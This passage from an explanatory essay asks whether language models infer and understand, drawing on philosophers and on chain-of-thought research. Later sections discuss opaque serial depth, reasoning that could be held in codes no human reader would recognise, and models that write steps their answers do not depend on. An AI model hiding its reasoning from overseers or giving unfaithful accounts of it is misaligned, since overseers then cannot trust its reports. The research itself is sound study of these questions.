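A machine would therefore need reusable parts and a rule that applies whatever the subject matter. The evidence on this is mixed. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the networks behind chatbots don't handle variables as such a rule requires. Millière and Buckner report a more encouraging experiment from 2025, in which Wu and colleagues trained a network on short programs where one variable refers to another (if a = 7, b = a and c = b, what is c?). The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training but later developed a general mechanism that followed the references whatever the names and values were. Because it was trained for one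 formal task, the experiment shows that this kind of network can learn such a mechanism, but not that any particular chatbot has.

The phrase "built in" also makes the account hard to refute. It means that the rule *would* describe every transition in its scope if the system made no slips, so a system that slips constantly could still have the rule. A low score therefore doesn't settle whether the system has it. The pattern of errors is more helpful, since slips caused by overload should increase with the length of a problem, while errors caused by association should vary with its topic. Even then, people make both kinds of error, and they are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable.

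In 2019 Cameron Buckner proposed a much less demanding account of inference, because he wanted one that covers infants and animals. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because giraffes kick, but these lions had learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. When a lioness sees a giraffe there, she judges that the situation is similar to the earlier ones and attacks. Buckner counts that judgment of similarity as an inference, and he considers inference a refined kind of association rather than its opposite.

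A language model could meet this standard without logical rules or sentence-like states. According to Millière and Buckner, its hidden states would have to change through procedures that generalise and respond to structure, not merely by activating memorised input-output pairs. A model might easily infer in Buckner's sense but not in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, so anyone who claims that a model infers should say which sense they mean.

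### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues give the argument this form:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Being rational here means making correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang base the second premise on what a model could have beliefs about. Because the model learned from text, its evidence would be about which words tend to follow which. For example, it might have evidence that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is". That is a fact about English sentences, and inferring from it where the French government sits would confuse words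 with things. The model may infer correctly if its conclusions are also about words.

The first premise allows for ordinary human error. Stoljar and Zhang argue that if a supposed thinker *never* responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to say that it wasn't a thinker than to call it a thoroughly irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that bad inferences are still inferences. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step marks the inference wrong rather than deciding that the student made none. They say this holds on all three accounts of inference. A person can wrongly take a premise to support a conclusion, a system could have a bad rule built in, and a lioness can misjudge the depth of the sand. (Millière and Buckner read the second account more strictly, as requiring rules that tend to preserve truth.) Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that anything irrational makes inferences,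 and that anything that makes inferences thinks.

That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Stoljar and Zhang. The teacher has plenty of other evidence that the student reasons, but Stoljar and Zhang imagine a system that gives no such evidence and question whether we should describe it as inferring at all.

The second premise looks more vulnerable, because a model trained only on words may still have states that are about other things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the hidden states of language models meet a key condition from each of the main naturalistic theories of representation. They are less sure whether models have beliefs and desires. But if some hidden states represent the world, a model's conclusions about it could be well supported, and researchers would have to find out how often they are.

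### If they think, do they only associate?

Having rejected that argument, Gottlieb and colleagues offer one of their own. They don't claim that language models think, only that if they do, they probably just associate:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, and rational intervention can't, the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways to directly change a language model's transitions.
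3. So a language model's transitions, if it has any, are probably associative.

*Extinction* weakens an association by repeatedly presenting one thing without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell stops salivating after hearing it many times without getting food. *Counterconditioning* attaches an opposite value, as when a collar shocks a dog each time it tries to leave the yard. Rational intervention, which means giving a reason, doesn't change an association. Someone who got sick from eating poisoned lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it long after learning that the poison was to blame.

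They then go through four ways to alter a trained model:

- *Continued pre-training* gives it more text to predict. Imagine a toy model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After enough of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it stops predicting that word. They count this as extinction.
- *Fine-tuning* adjusts the model to get better ratings. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model gradually stops writing it. They count this as counterconditioning.
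- *Changing a setting* such as temperature makes the choice of tokens more or less random. They say this doesn't act directly on any particular transition. It is more like an electrode that makes a person think of food during a maths problem, which would disrupt inference and association alike.
- *Chatting* is the difficult case. A model can change its answer when a user tells it something, and it can pick up a pattern from examples. Given 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, it continues 4 → 9. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

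Their case against chatting depends on *motivating reasons*, the reasons someone actually acts on. Health is a good reason to eat vegetables, but a child who eats them only to please her parents has a different motivating reason. They say that one has to believe a reason to act on it. Beliefs are standing states, and in a language model such states would have to be in the weights. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so nothing a user writes can become a belief or a motivating reason.

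They also consider whether a user might influence a model rationally by directing its attention. But on their view, we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when an inference controls it. Calling this influence rational would therefore assume that the model infers.

### Must a belief be stored in the weights?

The argument is weakest where it moves from beliefs to standing states. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgments as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A traveller who reads that the train leaves from platform 4 and turns left is acting on a reason, whether or not she remembers the number tomorrow. People can even reason from things they don't believe. Boghossian describes theoretical inference as movement between beliefs *or suppositions*, and a person can work out what would follow if the bank closed on Friday without believing that it will.

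Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a language model's weights, which store what it has learned, from the hidden states it computes for the text in front of it. They argue that these temporary states can be true or false of the world. A sentence in the prompt could therefore give the model a temporary premise without changing its weights.

Carroll's regress gives us a reason to want something to stay fixed, because the rule has to be different in kind from the premises it works on. In the formula next state = f(current state, new input), training sets f, and a conversation changes the state. If each new premise had to alter f before the system could use it, the system would have no settled way of responding to premises. We'd expect fixed weights in a system that applies one rule to many reasons, but we'd expect them equally in a system with a fixed set of associations, so we can't use them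 to tell which kind of system it is.

This leaves the second premise of the argument without enough support, though it doesn't show that language models infer. A remark in a prompt might change the answer simply because it contains a suggestive word. Experiments can separate the two possibilities. Suppose a user writes one of these sentences and then asks where Baltimore really is:

- "In my novel, Baltimore is in Texas."
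- "My uncle wrongly thinks Baltimore is in Texas."
- "Baltimore is not in Texas."

All three sentences put "Baltimore" next to "Texas", so a system that only linked the two words would lean towards "Texas" each time. A system that uses the meaning of the sentences should answer "Maryland" every time. If the user asks instead where Baltimore is in the novel, it should answer "Texas" after the first sentence and have no basis for an answer after the other two. Current chatbots would very likely pass a test this easy, perhaps because their training text contains many similar sentences. A harder version would use invented places and require the system to combine several premises.

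A premise held in this way still lacks much of what people expect from a belief. The model loses it when the conversation ends, and may give a different answer if the question is worded differently. So models may draw inferences from temporary premises while having few stable beliefs or none. A mind like that would be unfamiliar, but the idea isn't contradictory.

The argument also relies on treating training as conditioning. Even if that is right, how a transition came about doesn't show what kind of transition it is. Children learn long division partly by having their answers marked right or wrong, and they end up with a procedure. Gradual adjustment of the weights also produced the mechanism that followed references between variables. If Buckner is right that inference is a refined form of association, showing that models associate wouldn't rule out that they infer.

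### What understanding adds

Someone can draw a correct inference and understand very little. Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), starts from the fact that a person can know the reason for something, because an expert said so, without understanding it. To understand why p is true, where q is the reason, she thinks a person needs a group of abilities. In suitable circumstances they can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
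2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude p from q;
4. conclude a similar but different p′ from a similar but different q′;
5. give q as the reason when told p;
6. give q′ as the reason when told p′.

In James's example of a smoky railway carriage, the smoke clears when the train moves (p) because air streams across the top of the stovepipe (q). If the train is standing still but a strong wind blows across the pipe, a passenger who understands this will expect the smoke to clear, while a brakeman who knows only that it clears when the train moves has no reason to. If the train moves in the same direction and at the same speed as the wind, hardly any air crosses the pipe. The smoke should then stay, but the brakeman would expect it to clear.

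The fourth and sixth abilities are therefore the most revealing in a language model. Its training text is full of explanations, so a model could show the second and fifth abilities by repeating one. To predict what happens when the wind is behind the train, it has to apply the explanation.

Hills describes what people who understand can do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look instead at how a model might be organised inside, and distinguish three levels:

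- *Conceptual understanding*: the model has a direction in its hidden states for some thing or property, which connects the different forms in which it appears.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: it has learned facts that connect these features, and it keeps track as the world changes.
- *Principled understanding*: it no longer relies on many memorised facts, because it has found a compact mechanism that connects them.

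Clock arithmetic illustrates the third. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 gives 2. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and failed on the rest. With further training it learned to answer the others too, by representing numbers as rotations around a circle and combining the rotations. This single mechanism replaced the thousands of sums it had memorised.

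Beckmann and Queloz think findings of this kind make it increasingly hard to say that language models merely imitate, but only once a theory explains how the findings bear on what we mean by "understanding". That seems right. Their levels of understanding also suggest that a model's understanding varies by topic. A model could have a compact mechanism for clock arithmetic but only memorised remarks about stovepipes.

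### Block's table and Searle's room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that might have all of Hills's abilities and still understand nothing. Programmers store every sensible conversation up to some fixed length, say an hour. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would talk as well as an intelligent person for an hour.

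A common reply to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. If ten words on average could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10⁸⁰ possible exchanges of only 80 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block could accept this, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But since no real machine can hold such a table, wide-ranging success on new questions is good evidence that a machine is doing something other than looking up stored answers.

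Millière and Buckner add that language models produce text that is not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But they describe a subtler worry, that a model succeeds mainly on problems close to ones it has seen. Such a model would resemble a partial lookup table with some blending between entries, which is a much more realistic alternative to understanding than Block's complete table. To rule it out, an experimenter must either test the model on problems far from its training text or examine its hidden states.

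John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, challenges even those who judge understanding by a system's internal workings. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and passes out other symbols that are excellent answers, but he understands none of the Chinese. He has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

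The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the book and the paper, may understand Chinese, just as a brain may understand things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would be running a second system, whose understanding he needn't share. Another reply adds cameras and motors to the room to connect the symbols to things in the world. Searle thought the cameras would just deliver more symbols.

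The argument moves from what the man understands to what the whole system understands, and it isn't clear that this step is legitimate. It also relies on an imagined case that is very unlike a real one. A large language model does billions of multiplications for every token, and a man who did one a second would need about 32 years for each billion.

Searle is right that handling symbols correctly doesn't by itself make them *about* anything. On the naturalistic account that Millière and Buckner describe, a hidden state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. Probes and interventions can test for this. The state must also be capable of being wrong, which requires a standard of correctness. Training might supply that standard if it selected the state because it tracks what it represents. Searle wouldn't accept that meeting these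 conditions amounts to understanding.

### Six tests

These requirements lead to six tests for a system that reasons in steps:

1. The first asks whether the problem needs intermediate steps. If a system could look up or directly compute the answer, as Block's machine does, a correct answer is no evidence of sequential reasoning.
2. An inference requires the thinker to hold the conclusion because of the premises. The second test therefore asks whether the answer depends on the written steps.
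3. The premises also have to be good reasons. This requires checking whether each step is correct and follows from what came before, which is the standard that Stoljar and Zhang apply to a rational thinker.
4. A chain can contain good reasons that played no part in producing the answer, as with the child and her vegetables. Anyone who treats the text as the system's explanation of itself has to test whether it truthfully reports how the system reached its answer.
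5. Stoljar and Zhang and Searle all doubt that a chatbot's symbols connect with anything beyond symbols. One way to respond is to look for a world-model that the steps update.
6. Hills expects someone who understands to draw a different conclusion when the reasons change. A built-in rule should likewise survive a change of topic. So the last test is whether the reasoning carries over to changed problems.

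The test results are evidence of understanding but don't define it. A definition that required passing all six tests would exclude cases that many people accept, such as Buckner's lioness, which writes no steps, or a person who gives an inaccurate account of a sound decision. Passing is also little evidence of understanding outside the area tested, since a model might do well on all six with fractions and badly with contracts.

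Some philosophers would reject the tests altogether. Boghossian would say that a system nobody can hold responsible doesn't infer in the sense he cares about, however well it scores. Searle would say that a program could pass all six tests and understand nothing. Højer proposes measuring how little a model's predictions change when someone rewords a prompt without altering its logic, and how high a probability the model gives to conclusions that a logical rule licenses. He says good results would show only that the model's statistics are stable. He's right that these measures test stability, but a system with a built-in logical rule would show the same stability, so good results wouldn't support only his view.

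Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, would find most of this testing unnecessary. He asks ChatGPT what will happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and offers its answer as typical of the conclusions such models can draw about a situation. He thinks it takes little argument to show that the models infer once it's clear that they aren't simply copying. He is right if inferring means regularly reaching reasonable conclusions across many subjects, but by that standard a brakeman with enough reliable habits would also be inferring.

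## Does the problem need intermediate steps?

A chatbot asked for the capital of France may write a paragraph of reasoning before it answers "Paris". We would learn little from that paragraph, because the model could have answered at once. A chain of thought can matter only where a single run through the network isn't enough, so the first test is whether the problem needs intermediate steps.

### Why the number of layers matters

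Nearly all chatbots use a *transformer*, a network with a fixed stack of layers and attention between tokens. Within one run, each layer can use only what the layers below it have finished. A network with 60 layers can therefore do about 60 rounds of *serial computation*, which is work where a later operation can't begin until an earlier one has finished. A longer prompt increases the number of tokens the network processes side by side in each round, but not the number of rounds.

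Storing results for earlier tokens doesn't raise the limit. Layer 30 can use what the network had computed for those tokens by layer 29, but not what it computed for them at layer 50. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, so the network needs a chain to do more steps in sequence. Writing 100 tokens allows it to run 100 times, one after another.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written ones. The three Google DeepMind researchers calculated upper bounds for the company's Gemma 3 models and released software that does the same for other networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and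 colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a variant of the measure. Across models with public weights, this variant mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If newer models of this kind solve harder problems without writing steps, deeper networks are probably not the main reason.

### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone makes six swaps, and the system has to say where each cup ends up.

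| Swap | Positions | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | E B D C A |

So A finishes in position 5, B in 2, C in 4, D in 3 and E in 1.

Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap, so it follows the same formula, next state = f(current state, new input). A model that writes out the rows needs little computation for each one, while a model that answers immediately has to compute the last row from the list of swaps within its layers.

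Instead of taking the swaps one at a time, the model could combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and 5 and 6 into a third, all at once, and then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the list, so even 1,000 swaps need only about 10 rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, while the model has a fixed number of layers.

Some tasks have a shortcut. You can tell whether a light is on after many flicks of the switch by counting them, and a transformer can count in a fixed number of layers. Counting works because the order of the flicks doesn't matter, but the order of cup swaps does. Starting from A B C D E, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, while the same swaps in the other order give C A B D E. Counting the swaps still helps a little, since an even number can lead to only 60 of the 120 arrangements and an odd number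 to the other 60. With three or four cups, a more elaborate series of counts gives the whole answer. That method fails at five cups, for the same algebraic reason that no formula like the quadratic one solves every equation of the fifth degree.

Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, but there is good reason to doubt that one does. In 1989 David Barrington published a proof that any logical formula can be converted into a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the final arrangement shows whether the formula is true. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five cups through a list of any length, it could also evaluate logical formulas of any length. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible for the kind of parallel computation a transformer does.

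Writing down the arrangement after each swap removes the limit, because each run then applies only one swap. A longer list of swaps needs more text but no additional layers.

### How many steps are enough

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. A step is one token that the transformer writes before it answers, and n is the length of the input.

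| Steps allowed | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What some transformer can then compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Hardly more |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Anything that a device with a fixed set of states can do, such as tracking five cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

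Given a railway map with one-way lines, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps, or only a logarithmic number, can't decide for every map whether a route exists between two stations, but it can with about n² steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

The claims about what a transformer can't do with few steps depend on unproved but widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. They also assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. The results for more steps apply to an idealised transformer. Its attention gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, a token can't attend to itself, and the network can rescale a chosen part of a hidden state instead of the whole. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such a network can simulate a Turing machine,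 the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine.

Real networks store numbers at a fixed precision, usually 16 or 32 bits. For that case, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can use T steps to compute whatever a circuit of T logic gates can, roughly by writing down the output of one gate at a time. The hidden states must grow slightly with input length, and the theorem allows a different network for each length. Without steps, fixed precision tightens the limit on what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. Such a transformer cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements of five objects, and the proof relies on no unproven conjecture.

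Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers on a clock face, which a network can do in parallel, needed few layers. The other three tasks were composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit. Transformers without a chain of thought needed a great many layers for these three or failed altogether, while those with one succeeded as long as they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

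### What training finds

All these theorems are about what *some* setting of the weights could compute. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting or imply that a particular model fails on a particular list. For example, a 60-layer network has more than enough rounds to combine 20 swaps in pairs.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with small transformers on a version of the cup problem. Each item on the list was a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps, so there were 60 possible answers and a random guess had a 1 in 60 chance of being right. When trained to answer without a chain, two-layer networks could follow only about the first 8 items of a long list, four-layer networks about the first 30, and eight-layer networks about the first 110. Four-layer networks that wrote the running result after every item were correct at every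 length tested, up to 128 items.

Some failures in these experiments had little to do with depth. When the chain recorded the running result only after every second item, or less often, accuracy was no better than guessing. Yet networks of the same size could follow 30 items without a chain when training gave them the correct running result at every position. On another task that has a fixed-depth shortcut, networks without a chain hadn't learned the shortcut and got only a quarter of the 128-item lists right.

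The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues gave the 60-arrangement problem to Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, describing it in words as a series of rotations of an object. When it could write a chain, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3%. But without a chain the models did just as badly on control problems that a shortcut can solve, and a network with dozens of layers has more than enough of them to work through four rotations. So the result shows that these models needed written steps, but not that every transformer would.

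"This problem needs steps" can therefore mean that no transformer of fixed depth could solve it at every length, or that the model under test can't solve it without intermediate steps. An assessor can settle the second claim by experiment, and it is usually the one that matters for judging a particular chain.

### Facts that never appear together

Steps can also help when depth isn't a problem. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France gives the capital, and its page on Paris gives the climate, but few pages connect France with the climate of its capital. A model trained on those pages may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

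Suppose that rain in the hills affects a ferry only by raising the river. After heavy rain the river is high 80% of the time. The ferry stops running on 90% of days when the river is high and on 10% of other days. The chance that it stops after heavy rain is then

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

A model can work out how likely a ferry is to stop running when it rains from some texts about rain and rivers and others about rivers and ferries. If none of its training texts mention rain and ferries together and it has to answer immediately, it will tend to give the ferry's overall rate of stopping, regardless of the weather.

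Prystawski and colleagues tested this on ten artificial worlds. Each was a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, with tables of the probabilities. Each net had 100 variables that could be 0 or 1, and the researchers trained transformers from scratch on a million samples from each net. In the main condition, a sample showed only one neighbourhood, meaning a central variable and those within a few arrows of it, with some missing. The researchers also picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly connected, and never showed both variables of a pair together in training.

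They then asked the model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other. The model either answered directly, first generated values for the ideal variables in between, or first generated values for variables it selected itself. Generating intermediate variables brought the estimates closer to the true probabilities, but only when the training samples had grouped variables that influence one another. The variables the model selected worked about as well as the ideal ones. With intermediate steps, training on these local samples also took far less data than training on all the variables at once. The researchers proved that in the simplest case, a single line of variables in which only neighbours appear together, using the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly.

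If a chain helps on a question with two or three links, that doesn't show the question was too deep for one run. The model may have learned the links separately. It may also be able to connect them without writing anything, as Claude did when it went from spinning webs to spiders to eight legs.

### When written steps help in practice

Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets, and collected comparisons published by other researchers. Steps helped a great deal in maths and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations, which a dedicated symbolic solver did better. The models in these comparisons were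 prompted to reason, so the findings are a poor guide to current models that have had long training in writing chains of thought.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that on some problems chains help less as more steps are needed, contrary to what one might expect. They built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a formal proof showing whether it was true or false. They trained some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

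The title refers to the shapes of two loaves. Some problem sets were broad and fairly shallow, like a boule, with many different statements and shorter proofs. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on these, especially the larger ones. Other sets were narrow and mostly deep, like a baguette. The direct models did better on those, by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters on the deepest set. That set used the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons.

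This doesn't contradict the theorems, which don't guarantee that a trained model will carry out a long chain reliably. Many of the models that wrote proofs never reached a verdict on the deep problems. Tong and Çakar suggest in a shorter account, the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), that long chains also dilute the information a model needs for its answer. They base this on a theory of a simpler task in which the model must link facts such as "A implies B" and "B implies C".

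Tong and colleagues measured depth by counting the steps that one particular search procedure took to find a proof, but an answer may need far fewer. For example, a formal proof that five pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only four can be long, but anyone can see this by counting. The researchers used a harder version, in which each pigeon may use only certain holes, though the direct models may still have found some regularity that revealed the answer. All their models learned from supplied proofs, and a reasoning model that has developed its own way of writing steps through reinforcement learning might do better on deep problems.

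### Dots instead of steps

A chain of thought gives the network extra tokens as well as words, and the extra tokens can sometimes be enough without the words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether any three codes in a list of three-digit codes add up to 000 when you add each column separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. For example, 754, 221 and 135 do, because every column adds up to 10. With 12 codes on the list, the network was right 66% of the time when it answered at once, which is near chance, and 100% of the time when it answered after a row of dots.

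The dots give the network extra positions at which to compute. It can add two of the codes at each dot, all at the same time, because no addition depends on the result of another. A later layer can then check whether a third code completes one of the sums. But the dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They allow more parallel work but no more serial work, so they can't replace the written arrangements in a growing cup problem.

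The network needed special training to use the dots. Half its training examples had dots, and half had written chains whose steps didn't depend on one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, the dots didn't help. The dots also didn't help in eight of nine runs when later steps in the written chains depended on earlier results, as they do in ordinary reasoning. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on common benchmarks.

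Some models now do better when given filler text before they answer. Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro, with no training for the purpose, improved from 18% to 34% on questions with three links when 300 counting numbers came before the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports similar gains in models with public weights. On equations such as "if a = 51 and b = 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?", filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, went from 31% to 46% with its written reasoning switched off. But a large Qwen 3 model improved only slightly on a spelling task and not at all on addition.

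Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values such as b from the hidden states at the filler tokens. The values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered without filler. The computation therefore looked like an ordinary single run spread over more tokens, which fits the theory that filler adds room for computation but not depth.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried filler on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The best filler varied by model and task. Every kind they tried helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. They also found that the gain on multiplication survived even when they prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before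 them. Those tokens couldn't have been working on the question, so filler must sometimes help in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Merrill told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The results with dots support this for problems that a model can solve in parallel. On serial problems the chain has to carry information because, as He and colleagues proved, a model that gets text unrelated to its chain's content can do no better than a computation of fixed depth. The information could still be in a code no human reader would recognise. A fixed number of latent steps, like those in Coconut, doesn't remove the limit either, because the number has to grow with the problem.

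### Running the test

The test compares a model's accuracy with and without a chain as the problem requires more serial work. With the cups, it could go like this:

1. Generate random lists of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 swaps, a few hundred of each, and use a program to find the correct final arrangements. Ask for the whole arrangement, since a guess at one cup's position is right a fifth of the time.
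2. Have the model answer each list immediately, then again after a chain of thought. With a reasoning model, switch off its reasoning for the immediate answers and make sure that it writes only the arrangement.
3. Repeat the test with filler in place of the chain, using about as many tokens.
4. Ask a control question about the same lists that needs little serial work, such as how many of the swaps involve position 3.
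5. Plot accuracy against the number of swaps for each condition.

Immediate answers may get worse as the lists grow, while answers after a chain stay accurate. If filler doesn't help and the model can still answer the control question immediately on long lists, the cup problem probably needs serial work that the model can do only in writing. If immediate answers to the control question get worse just as quickly, the length of the prompt may be the cause. If filler helps as much as the chain, the model may only have needed the extra tokens. If immediate answers to the cup problem stay accurate throughout, the model doesn't need to write steps for lists of that length, though it may still go through a sequence in its hidden states.

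Accuracy after a chain can also fall because the model makes an error partway through or runs out of tokens before it finishes. A model that gets each row right 99% of the time will complete 100 rows without an error only about 37% of the time. Neither failure shows that the steps were useless, so the tester should record where each chain first goes wrong and whether it reached an answer. Formatting can distort the immediate answers too. Baherwani and colleagues found that some word lists used as filler lowered one model's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped giving short answers.

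Memorised answers are harder to detect. They make a problem look as if it needs no intermediate steps, when the model may still need them for other examples of the same problem. There are only 100 possible lists of two swaps, so a model could easily have seen them all, but there are 10²⁰ lists of 20, so a fresh random one is almost certainly new. Well-known exam and competition problems are not new in this way, so a model that immediately gives the right answer to one may have solved it in a single run or may have seen the solution during training. Changing the numbers and asking again is a simple way to check.

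## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model's answer may not depend on the steps it wrote down, even if the problem requires intermediate steps. The model may be like a student who has seen the answer key and fills in the working. So the second test changes a written step and checks whether the answer or its probability changes.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

The question can affect the answer in two ways:

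- question → chain of thought → answer
- question → answer

In the longer route, the chain is a *mediator*, meaning it passes the question's influence on to the answer. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) represents the chain this way and adds the model's stored knowledge as another influence. The direct route is always available because attention gives the network access to the question while it produces the answer. A model can use both routes at once, so the answer can depend on the chain to varying degrees.

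An experimenter can't separate the routes by changing the question, since that affects both. If only the chain changes, any effect on the answer must have come through the chain. This kind of dependence is different from faithfulness, though many researchers call it that. In the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number it writes, each new number depends on the written ones, but the written numbers still mislead anyone who takes them at face value.

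### Following a step or skipping it

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a task small enough to show the two routes exactly. They trained three-layer transformers on clock arithmetic with 97 hours, where −1 becomes 96. Each training example had a sum, one intermediate step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

A network that follows the step computes the answer from "18 − 19" and ignores the original sum. A network that skips the step computes it from "2 × 9 − 19" and ignores what comes in between. Both answer 96, so no number of correct chains will tell them apart. Changing 18 to 30 does:

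| Text before the answer | Network that follows the step | Network that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 30 − 19 | 11 | 96 |

The researchers also put random errors into the steps of the training chains but left the final answers correct, so a network could predict more answers by skipping the steps. When only a few steps were wrong, the networks still learned to follow them, but above a certain error rate they switched sharply to skipping. With no errors, either method would have fitted the training data perfectly, yet the networks followed the steps. Wang and colleagues think this is because following takes one operation and skipping takes two. In a version where skipping took three operations, the networks kept following the steps at higher error rates, which is consistent with this explanation.

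In one run, with errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the original sums, the network followed the step at the start of training but skipped it by the end. In between, its answer depended on both the step and the sum. When the two disagreed, it gave all 97 numbers about the same probability.

These chains had a single intermediate step, and the training used no reinforcement learning, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often chatbots skip steps. But it shows how ordinary training can produce a network that writes a step and then doesn't use it.

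### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a step can matter. They stop the model right after the step, make it answer, and measure the probability it then assigns to the answer it gave after its full chain.

- *Necessity* is how much that probability falls when they alter the step and leave the earlier steps alone.
- *Sufficiency* is how much it falls when they alter the step after already altering the earlier ones.

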